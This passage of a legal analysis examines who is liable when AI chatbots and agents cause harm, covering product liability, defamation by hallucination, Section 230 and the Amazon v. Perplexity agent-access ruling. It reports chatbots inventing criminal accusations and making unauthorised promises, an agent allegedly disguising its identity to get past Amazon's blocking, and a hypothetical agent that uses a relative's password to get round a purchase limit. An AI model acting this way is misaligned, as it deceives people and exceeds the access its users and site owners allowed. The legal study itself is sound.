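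Nine state courts may now answer the same questions differently. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, predicted in September that Florida's complaint would be a "playbook" for other plaintiffs, and the October suits confirmed his prediction within six weeks. Florida's attorney general does not seem content with existing law. He has called for a statute that would fine companies whose chatbots take part in crimes and make them pay the victims, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

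### Software as a product in the EU

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines "product" to include software, which settles by statute the point that OpenAI disputes in Florida. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. Its recitals mention AI systems and explain that software is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or on a distant server. The maker of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Developers of free, open-source software are exempt if they supply it outside commercial activity.

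A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must take into account the uses the maker could reasonably foresee, the needs of the people the product is meant for, and the product's ability to keep learning after release. Compensation covers death and personal injury, including medically recognized damage to psychological health.

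The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case, which matters because even the makers of language models can't fully explain them. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant documents, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

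A recital in the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive states that information is not a product, and gives the content of media files and e-books as examples. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result for newspapers in 2021. An Austrian paper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have written minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

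A European defendant will therefore argue that a chatbot's reply is information, like the newspaper's advice about horseradish. The claimant can answer that the newspaper only printed its columnist's mistake, whereas the chatbot's software produced the harmful words, and producing words is its purpose. The claimant's argument seems better, because a program that regularly gives dangerous answers to vulnerable people is working badly by any ordinary standard. No court has yet ruled on this argument.

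### One harmful reply under each label

Suppose Anna, who is 30, tells a general-purpose chatbot over several weeks that she sees no future for herself. One night it agrees with her and advises her not to worry her sister. She harms herself, survives and sues. The company's records show that its safeguards often failed late in long conversations, and that engineers had a fix ready a month earlier but managers postponed it.

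Anna and the fix are invented, but the failure is realistic. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That October it estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. It also reported that an updated model followed the company's guidelines in 91 per cent of a set of difficult test conversations, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version.

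If the court treats the reply as speech, the judge considers its content and whether an exception to protection applies. A bleak opinion probably fits no exception. The exceptions for encouraging harm also tend to depend on the speaker's state of mind, and Anna can't show that anyone at the company wanted her to suffer. A friend who sent her the same words out of cruelty might face greater liability than the company, because the friend meant to hurt her.

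If the chatbot is a product, the focus shifts from a single reply to how often the chatbot fails. Anna's expert can run the old and corrected versions on the same few thousand test conversations and compare their rates of harmful replies, as OpenAI did with its own models. The company can answer that the fix would have made the chatbot refuse too many harmless requests, or that no version is perfect. If the chatbot is a service, the jury asks whether a careful company would have waited a month.

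| Label | What Anna's lawyers concentrate on | What the postponed fix proves |
|---|---|---|
| Protected speech | The words of the reply and who intended them | Very little |
| Product (US) | How often the chatbot fails, compared with a safer design | A safer design was available |
| Service | What the company knew and did | The company may have been careless |
| Product (EU) | The safety that users are entitled to expect | The chatbot probably fell short of it, whatever the reason for the delay |

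Anna could also claim that the company falsely advertised its chatbot as safe for people in distress. She would need to have seen the advertisements, but it would hardly matter whether the court treated the chatbot's reply as speech or as a product.

Whichever label a court applies to the chatbot, she also has to show that its reply contributed to what she did. The written conversation shows what the chatbot told her, but she was in despair before she opened the app that night, and the company will argue that she would have harmed herself anyway. In an American court she would have to prove otherwise, while a European court could presume the connection if she shows that it is likely and that the technology makes full proof too difficult.

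## Whose statement a false output is, and who knows it is false

Anna's chatbot agreed that she had no future, which is an opinion. Other chatbots have produced text accusing real people of crimes that never happened. Engineers call such an output a hallucination, meaning fluent text that is false or refers to something that does not exist. A person accused in this way can sue for defamation, a branch of law that courts developed with human accusers in mind.

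In the United States, a defamation claimant normally has to prove that the defendant published a false statement of fact about them, was at fault and caused harm. Publishing means conveying the statement to someone other than the claimant. A private individual usually needs to show only negligence. A public figure must show "actual malice", which means that the defendant, with or without spite, knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

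Companies warn users that chatbots make mistakes, so they can argue that nobody should read an output as a statement of fact. No employee sees an output before the user does, so it is unclear who published it and whose knowledge a court should examine.

### The radio host and the warnings

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits the gun-rights site AmmoLand.com, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation. When he pasted in parts of the complaint, ChatGPT summarized them accurately. When he gave it a link instead, it replied that it had no internet access. He kept trying, and it produced a summary in which the foundation accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money (AEI, *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy*, 2025). The real complaint did not mention Walters. Riehl knew within 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made up the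 accusation, and he never published it.

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. OpenAI first argued that ChatGPT was a tool, not a publisher, according to Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host*. Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case, giving little explanation in her one-page order. On May 19, 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, she granted OpenAI summary judgment on three independent grounds.

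Her first ground was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating "actual facts". According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*, OpenAI had made a broader argument, suggesting that outputs are "probabilistic" and so can never really be factual statements. That is a mistake, because how software chooses words doesn't determine what the words mean. Sampling explains why ChatGPT might accuse Walters in one conversation and not in another, but a reader who sees the accusation is still reading a claim about a real man.

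Cason relied on Riehl's circumstances instead. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, and it had told him that it could not open the link and had no information about the period when the foundation sued. These warnings concerned the answer he was reading. OpenAI's standing notice that output may be inaccurate is much weaker evidence, because it accompanies true and false answers alike and so can't help the reader tell them apart. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that suits of this kind are pointless if such notices are enough to defeat them. Tedone (2026), in *AI one year on*, expects the reasoning to become harder to sustain as people come to trust chatbots more.

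Walters argued that OpenAI, by repeatedly warning users that its statements were unreliable, showed that it knew it was circulating falsehoods (Law360, *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*). Cason rejected this argument in her second ground, on fault. She reasoned that holding a publisher negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes would amount to strict liability, and that no company could then operate a language model, however careful it was. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, and he did not contest the OpenAI expert's claim that the company's efforts to reduce errors were industry-leading.

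The third ground was that Walters had admitted he suffered no damage. He would probably have had trouble in England too, because a claimant there must show serious harm to reputation, and the only reader did not believe the accusation. Cason's ruling is a weak precedent because it came from a trial court and the facts were very unfavorable to the claimant.

### Google's own words

A year later, the Munich court that had ruled for GEMA over song lyrics considered a false output that anyone might have seen. It appeared in one of Google's AI Overviews, which are summaries that a language model writes above the ordinary search results. In January 2026, someone searched for a Munich publishing house and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview answered yes and described subscription traps, changing company names and unreachable customer service. Google's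 system had confused the publisher with other companies.

The publisher and a subsidiary complained by letter and then through Google's online form. Google asked for more information three weeks later. On May 28, 2026, the court granted an interim injunction that forbade most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. In the published judgment, LG München I (2026), the court held that the overview was Google's own content and that Google was directly responsible for it.

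The judges gave two reasons for calling the overview Google's own statement. It presented the results in new words and a new structure, including advice on what customers should do. More importantly, it contained claims that none of the linked pages made. One cited page was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers. A judge can easily check this second reason by reading the linked pages.

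Google compared the overview to a list of search results. Germany's highest civil court had held in 2018 that a search engine does not have to act until it receives specific notice of an obvious violation. That court reasoned that people need search engines to use the internet, and that search engines cannot investigate every page they list. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to overviews, because people can search without them and Google can compare its own summary with the pages behind it without contacting their authors. If Google were not responsible, the publishers would also have had nobody to sue over the invented claims, because no website had made them.

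Google also argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The court replied that a false front-page headline does not become lawful because the article inside corrects it. The overview was understandable on its own and gave no warning that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be of little use if everyone had to check every link.

Walters lost partly because Riehl knew the statement was false, but in Munich it did not matter what Google or its users knew. German law requires fault for damages, but not for an order to stop a harmful statement. The judges did not need to decide whether Google has to check an overview only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. Google announced an appeal in June, according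 to Moody (2026) in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*.

The court also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual. It treated some of the accusations as opinions, which German law protects strongly, but reasoned that an algorithm had produced them and that they were not anyone's conviction. Google is therefore responsible for the words as its own but doesn't get the full protection that a person expressing an opinion would. These positions are compatible because a company can be responsible for what its machine produces without believing it.

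### Starbuck and the chatbot's confession

Robby Starbuck, an American activist, alleges that Google's chatbots described him as an accused rapist, a convicted criminal and a participant in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. He lists 22 false statements from August 14 to October 17, 2025, some about an ex-wife who does not exist. Google asked a Delaware court to dismiss the suit but did not contend that any of the statements was true. On July 24, 2026, the judge refused to dismiss it (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

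Some of Starbuck's evidence is the chatbot's own output. He alleges that it admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users and having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that he wanted the court to disbelieve everything the chatbot had produced about him except its confessions. Judge Adams replied that she could not assume in Google's favor that the confessions were false. At this stage, Delaware judges ask only whether a claim is possible, and she thought it possible that the chatbot tracks its users and understands its own design.

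This is very unlikely, given how language models work. To count the users, the software would have had to search records of other people's conversations and recognize false claims about one man. A model's weights contain no such records, because they do not change while people chat, and nothing in the opinion indicates that Google had connected the chatbot to its logs. The confession of bias is also unreliable because a model, unlike a person who admits a plan, usually has no memory of the plan being made: it does not remember its engineers' meetings. Claude 3.5 Haiku could not correctly describe even how it had added two numbers. When a user keeps accusing a model of bias, a text about a biased chatbot is also an easy continuation for it to write.

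Adams accepted the chatbot's confession only as an allegation, which Starbuck can now investigate. Starbuck's lawyers can ask whether the chatbot had access to the logs, and either side can put the same question to the chatbot in a hundred new conversations. If it gives a different number of users each time, it made the number up.

| | Walters | Munich publishers | Starbuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who read the claim | One journalist, who disbelieved it | Potentially anyone making the search | Two people who asked him about it, and allegedly many more |
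| Warnings | Repeated, some within the conversation | None in the overview itself, the court found | Not yet in evidence |
| Complaint before the suit | No request for a retraction | Letter and online form | Public posts and two letters |
| Fault required | Negligence or actual malice | None, for an order to stop | Actual malice |
| Result | OpenAI won | Interim injunction | Suit continues |

### Whose knowledge counts

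Both sides agreed, for the purposes of the motion, that Starbuck is a public figure, so he has to prove actual malice. In a suit against an organization, the claimant must trace that state of mind to the people responsible for the publication, who at a newspaper would be the reporter and the editors. Walters also had difficulty doing this. An article from the Dallas Bar Association (2026) raises the question of how a test of a human's subjective state of mind could apply to a language model at all.

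The model's own knowledge is the least promising basis for finding that someone knew an output was false. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied hallucinations in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model declined by default to answer questions about people, but that internal signals for familiar names switched this default off. A hallucination could occur when a name triggered these signals but the model had little information about the person, which is closer to a mistake than to a lie. Even if researchers found a model that represented a claim as false and produced it anyway, a judge would still need a legal reason to attribute that knowledge to the company's staff.

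Engineers know that their models make mistakes, but Cason wanted evidence that someone at OpenAI could have known that the particular output would probably be false. Suppose that a service gives a billion answers a day and one in a thousand contains a false claim. Its engineers can be sure that it will give about a million false answers a day, but each answer is 99.9 per cent likely to be accurate. Error rates vary with the subject, though. If a company's tests showed that most of its chatbot's answers about the criminal records of little-known people were false, an engineer who left that function running would know that the next such answer was probably false. Walters offered no such evidence, and a better-prepared claimant might look for it in a company's test results.

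The strongest basis for a claim is what the company knew after receiving a complaint. Starbuck complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, and a Google employee corresponded with him. His lawyers' letters reached Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Google told the press that his complaints mostly concerned hallucinations by Bard, an earlier chatbot, and that it had addressed them in 2023 (PPC Land, *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*).

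Adams had not seen the letters, and their contents matter. A complaint that a chatbot called someone a rioter does not show that it will next call him a rapist. But a company that has received reports of several invented accusations about one man has good reason to expect more, and it can block answers about him while it investigates. Adams left open whether the legal department was among those responsible for the outputs, noting that managing such a system is a team effort.

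A company might try to avoid knowledge by leaving all the checking to software. In a California case about fraudulent advertisements on Facebook, Meta answered a claim that it should have spotted the fraud by pointing out that its review was automated. Judge Richard Seeborg called this response "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use the software and could not then plead ignorance. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes him for passing too quickly over the question of when a machine knows something. But his reasoning only prevents the company from benefiting from its decision not to look, which does not require the machine to know anything.

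### Information provided by another

American internet companies have a defence that could make these questions irrelevant. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If one user defames another on Facebook, the victim can sue the author but not Meta. A service loses this protection for content it helped create. Google did not raise the defence in its motion against Starbuck, so Adams did not consider it.

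The argument for protecting chatbots under Section 230 is that a model only recombines what other people have written. Some courts have also protected services whose algorithms are neutral about content, and a lawyer interviewed by Fortune expected judges to extend the protection as far as they could. But Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, thinks it does not cover chatbots, according to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar during a Supreme Court hearing, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. In Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, a lawyer for Starbuck argues that the Section 230 defence should fail whenever a claimant can prove that the false information did not exist before the chatbot produced it.

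That test makes sense because it depends on where the claim came from, not on how a model works. A model's sentences all draw on other people's writing, but so do a journalist's. Nobody provided the information that Walters had embezzled money. A company whose chatbot accurately quotes a defamatory web page has a much better argument, and a summary that repeats the page's accusation in new words falls somewhere in between.

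The argument that a model only passes on other people's information is also awkward for companies facing copyright suits, where they maintain that their models produce new text and do not store their sources. A court could accept both positions for different outputs, but a company would find it hard to make both as general claims.

In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors who had lost money on Chinese penny stocks alleged that Meta's AI tools had written part of the advertisements that deceived them. In March 2026, Judge Seeborg refused to apply Section 230 because the tools had added language of their own, even though they did so in response to the fraudsters' instructions. The same day, in *Suddeth v. Meta*, he dismissed a similar claim, which alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements more widely.

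The investors in *Bouck* still lost in June. Seeborg reasoned that if Meta had helped write the false statements, the suit was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute barred the investors from bringing it under state law. The March ruling therefore remains one trial judge's view of what the investors alleged. Congress could settle the point, but a bill to deny AI companies the protection failed in the Senate after Ted Cruz objected.

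### Truthful until altered

In all these disputes, a model produces something false by itself, but two executive orders by President Trump treat falsehood mainly as something that people introduce. The first, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, of July 23, 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Its main example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers.

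The second order, of December 11, 2025, concerns state laws. It claimed that Colorado's 2024 statute against algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. It directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs". It also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, to explain when that ban overrides such laws.

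The argument is that a model's outputs are truthful, that a state makes the developer change them, and that selling the changed model deceives customers. Google's Gemini image generator is a fair example of a harmful change. Google admitted in 2024 that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had failed to exclude cases where that was plainly wrong.

But developers don't start with a truthful model and then make it less truthful. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the words that actually follow in its training text, whether or not they are true. For many facts, the model cannot do better than guess. Adam Kalai and colleagues showed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. They also found that common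 tests encourage guessing, because a guessed birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point and "I don't know" earns nothing.

Later training can make a model more truthful, less truthful, or both in different respects. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, training on human feedback greatly improved the model's score on a test of common misconceptions but made its stated confidence a poorer guide to whether it was right. The July order itself requires developers to alter their models, because it calls for models to acknowledge uncertainty, and developers have to train them to do that reliably.

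The order's argument is stronger for software that scores people. A lender could make its repayment predictions less accurate in order to equalize rejection rates between groups. As passed, Colorado's statute required reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as lending and hiring, but it did not require equal rates. If a lender's training data contained few people from one group, reducing the bias could make the scores more accurate.

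Agencies have acted on both orders. In December 2025 the White House budget office told departments to write the two principles into their contracts for language models and gave them until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. Vendors must supply documentation and a way for users to report bad outputs, but the office advised departments against demanding a model's weights. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An FTC statement could not override a state law by itself. A judge would have to decide whether the federal ban on deception overrides the state law, and what it means for a loan score to be truthful.

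## Whether an AI agent is its user's tool or an actor

An AI agent's text, unlike a false accusation, can do harm even if nobody reads it, because software carries it out as instructions. If the agent's language model outputs an instruction to click "Add to basket", a program around the model clicks the button and passes the new page back to the model, which chooses the next step. This loop continues until the model signals that the task is finished or someone stops it. Engineers call software an agent when it pursues a goal this way, choosing each step based on what has happened so far.

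In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on another person's behalf and under that person's control. If a collector sends an agent to an auction and the agent wins a vase, the collector has to pay for it. The agent owes the collector loyalty, and the collector can sue an agent who bids above the agreed limit. Nobody can sue a program, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" (quoted in Wu, 2026, *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*).

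Because law and AI share the word "agent", it is easy to assume who is responsible. *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* (Yona, 2026) reports that the AI company Perplexity advertises its web browser, Comet, as "the browser that works for you", which makes the user sound in charge. A US appeals court ruling on the same browser refers to "Perplexity's AI agent", which makes the company sound in charge, but the court held that the user was the one acting.

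### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Comet has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Finding a product on Amazon works like this:

1. The user tells the Assistant what to look for.
2. The browser, running on the user's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Those servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site.
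5. The Assistant carries them out in the browser, which contacts Amazon again.

Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and stay in the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent can identify itself through the browser's user-agent string, text that tells a website what software is visiting. Amazon alleged that Comet sent Google Chrome's string instead, according to HaystackID, an electronic evidence company. Amazon tried to block the Assistant, sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter, and sued on November 4, 2025.

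In its suit against Perplexity, Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking statute, which punishes whoever "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and also allows civil suits. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as Search Engine Journal reported. Her order barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy the data it had collected there. The order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit suspended it on March 17 while considering the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

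On August 4 a unanimous panel lifted the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. To access a computer is to enter it, or a part of it such as a folder. The Supreme Court had said so in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).
2. Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's. Only the user's browser does.
3. The Assistant can't be the one accessing Amazon, because the statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person".
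4. So the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity does not.

The third step, the one people quote, settles less than it seems to. The statutory definition of "whoever" that Smith cited includes companies (McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). A hacker who runs a password-guessing script still breaks in, even though the script isn't a person. Calling the Assistant a tool shows that the Assistant did not access Amazon, but it doesn't show whose tool it was.

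The court based its answer on the fact that all contact with Amazon ran through the user's computer. Someone who tells a friend over the phone which buttons to press has not accessed the website. But if the caller takes over the friend's screen with remote-control software, most people would say that the caller is accessing it. Comet falls between the two. The user starts the task on her own computer and in her own account, but the software that chooses the clicks runs on Perplexity's servers, and the Assistant clicks without waiting for her. Amazon argued that Perplexity was accessing the site because its servers sent the instructions. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a shopper's address.

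Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for using Facebook's computers with users' consent after Facebook had withdrawn permission. Smith answered that the judges in that case had assumed that the company accessed Facebook and had discussed only whether it had authorization. In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a trial judge found no access by a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to users. Smith acknowledged that the Assistant does more than that, but Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that with both the extension and the Assistant, the company's own servers were not involved in the exchange.

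Smith also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favor. If Perplexity was hacking Amazon, its customers might be guilty of helping, and he thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to criminalize shopping with an AI browser. This is the court's best argument, and it doesn't depend on how the Assistant works.

The reasoning fits California's anti-hacking statute less well. That statute defines access to include "causing input to" a computer, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user* (2026), and Perplexity's servers determine which clicks become input to Amazon's. The panel held that the user still caused the access, but a judge could as easily have found that the user and Perplexity both caused it.

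Smith limited the ruling to this statute, this product and the evidence so far. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", he wrote, and he left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to be the one entering Amazon's servers. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, thinks judges will now have to distinguish helping users to act from acting oneself, a line that nobody has drawn. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon could still restrict its customers through its terms of service. LinkedIn, for example, failed to stop the data company hiQ with the CFAA in 2022, but later that year won a $500,000 judgment for breach of its user agreement.

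On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, warning of "potentially destructive AI agents" in a petition quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the suit continues before Chesney. Amazon may not always want agents treated as independent actors, since its own "Buy for Me" feature, as Wu points out, completes purchases on other retailers' websites.

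### An agent left alone for days

Suppose Ben, who runs a café, asks an agent on Monday to keep him supplied with oat milk at the lowest price, and doesn't check on the agent until Friday. On Wednesday, Amazon limits each customer to ten cartons. The agent finds the password to Ben's sister's account in an old email and orders more in her name.

If the agent runs in a browser on Ben's computer, the main fact behind the Perplexity ruling still holds, so Ben accessed the account. But the CFAA punishes only intentional access, and Ben did not know that the agent had used his sister's password. The provider's servers never contacted Amazon, and the agent isn't a person. So everyone could escape liability under the statute, although a person who did the same thing on purpose would be an obvious defendant.

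If the agent runs on the provider's servers instead, the provider's computers do contact Amazon, and the ruling no longer protects the company in the same way, even if the model, the instruction and the clicks are identical. Agents are moving in this direction. Wu's example is OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, introduced in July 2025, which works on its own virtual computer.

| Arrangement | Computer that contacts Amazon | User's part | Who accesses Amazon, on the court's reasoning |
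|---|---|---|---|
| Comet, in the lawsuit | The user's | Starts each task | The user |
| Ben's agent, in his browser | Ben's | One instruction on Monday | Ben, though he did not intend it |
| Ben's agent, on the provider's servers | The provider's | One instruction on Monday | Undecided, with more risk for the provider |

The court also noted that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", since it needs the user's direction and Perplexity's instructions. It did not say how much direction is enough. A one-sentence instruction from Ben on Monday is a weak basis for treating everything the agent does by Friday as his act. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) predicts that the line between a tool that a user directs and an independent service will become harder to draw.

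Wu would replace the test of which computer contacts the site with a test of whose task the agent was performing. A provider whose agent carries out a user's task would presumptively share the user's right to be on the site, but would lose that protection if it used the visit for its own ends, such as gathering data to sell. This test is better for ordinary shopping because the outcome would no longer depend on which machine runs the software.

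It works less well for Ben, because the agent did not use his sister's account for the provider's benefit or for any purpose he had approved. Wu attributes the intention that the CFAA requires to the person whose task the agent was performing. Ben would then be held to an intention he never had, unless a judge decided that the agent had gone beyond its task, in which case no one would have the required intention.

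Proving what happened would be difficult too. HaystackID points out that records of an agent's steps may be stored on the provider's servers and deleted on the provider's schedule. If Amazon sued Ben but not the provider, either side might have to subpoena the provider to find out what his agent had done.

### An airline's chatbot and a promise of 100,000 yuan

Companies sometimes try to treat their own software as the actor. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that Moffatt could book a flight and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline did not allow this and refused the refund, so Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides small claims.

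In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot's information accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, according to Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*.

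Air Canada's argument would have failed even if its chatbot had been an agent in the legal sense. A company is normally liable for what its agents tell customers in the course of their work, so Air Canada would also have owed the refund if a human clerk had given the same advice.

In 2025, a user in China surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about university admissions, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he challenged it, the chatbot replied that it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and advised him to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, and the court dismissed the claim in January 2026. City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay* quotes the court as saying that AI lacks the capacity for civil rights and so "cannot make legally recognized expressions of intent". Neither side appealed,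 and the judgment is final, according to Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*.

The chatbot lacks legal capacity, but that can't explain the result by itself. An online shop's software has no legal capacity either, yet the shop has to deliver when the software confirms an order, because the shop set it up to make sales. The stronger reason, reported in Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*, is that the developer had not authorized the chatbot to make binding promises. The chatbot's offer to pay 100,000 yuan for a wrong answer about a campus is also hard to take seriously. The court treated the chatbot as a service, so Liang had to prove fault and harm, and he could not show that the false information had harmed him.

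Neither the tribunal nor the court accepted that a chatbot could be responsible for itself, but Moffatt won and Liang lost. Moffatt had relied on information about the airline's own fares when buying a ticket, while Liang wanted the company to honor a promise that nobody there had made or authorized.

### Confidential conversations

Whether a chatbot is a tool or a third party also seemed to matter in two American rulings of February 10, 2026, on whether an opponent can obtain a person's conversations with one. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between clients and their lawyers for the purpose of legal advice, and a client who shares them with an outsider normally loses it. The work-product doctrine covers materials prepared for litigation, and a person loses that protection only by disclosing them to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one.

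Bradley Heppner, an executive whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to write reports on his possible defence after learning he was a target of the investigation. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the conversations. Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal trial court in Manhattan ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered them. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) explained that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it. Anthropic's privacy policy also allowed the company to train on the conversations and to disclose them to others, including regulators. Rakoff wrote that even if Heppner had typed in privileged information, he gave up the privilege by sharing it with "Claude and Anthropic", just as he would have by sharing it with any other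 outsider.

The only outsider to whom Heppner could have disclosed his secrets was Anthropic, whose computers received the text and whose employees could have handed it over. If he had run a downloadable model on his own laptop, the text would have stayed there. A judge who counted the model itself as an outsider would have had to hold that, even then, Heppner had disclosed his secrets by typing them into a program on his own computer.

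Sohyon Warner, who was suing her former employer without a lawyer, used ChatGPT to help write her filings. The defendants demanded everything about her use of AI, and she replied that they "cannot discover what I think", according to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti, in Michigan, refused the demand under the work-product doctrine. He wrote that chatbots "are tools, not persons", even if administrators could see the text, according to eDiscovery Today's *Preoccupation with Plaintiff's Use of AI* (2026). Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* quotes him as adding that if uploading a document ended the protection, the protection would disappear "in nearly every modern drafting environment".

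Swapping the descriptions would not have changed either result.

| | *Heppner* | *Warner* |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the chatbot | A defendant with lawyers, on his own initiative | A plaintiff representing herself |
| Protection at issue | Privilege and work product | Work product |
| Judge's description | An outside party | A tool |
| Under the other description | Still no communication with a lawyer, and no work for one | Still no disclosure to an adversary |

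Some commentators had compared Claude to an online word processor. Rakoff answered that using a word processor isn't privileged either, because privilege depends on a trusting relationship between people. Even if ChatGPT had been a human typist, Warner would not have revealed her arguments to the defendants by telling them to the typist.

Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* concludes that the two judges applied the same principles to different facts. That explains most of the difference between the rulings, since Warner was in effect her own lawyer. But the judges also read the work-product doctrine differently. The federal rule for civil cases covers documents that a party prepares herself. Rakoff, in a criminal case, held that the doctrine protects lawyers' thinking, and he disagreed with *Shih v. Petal Card*, a 2021 ruling from his own court that had protected a litigant's own preparations.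 McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls this part of his decision surprising. Another judge might have protected Heppner's reports without taking a different view of what Claude is.

In dictum, Rakoff also suggested that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, Claude might have counted as something like a lawyer's agent, a status that courts have given to accountants who help lawyers understand a client's books. This implies that the same program could be an outsider or a lawyer's agent depending on whether a lawyer told the client to use it, which is sensible because the instruction would change what the client was doing and for whom. National Law Review points out that no court has yet decided the question for a client who uses a business version of a chatbot on a lawyer's instructions.

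### Acts that nobody foresaw

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law would have stopped Air Canada from making the argument that Rivers attributed to the airline.

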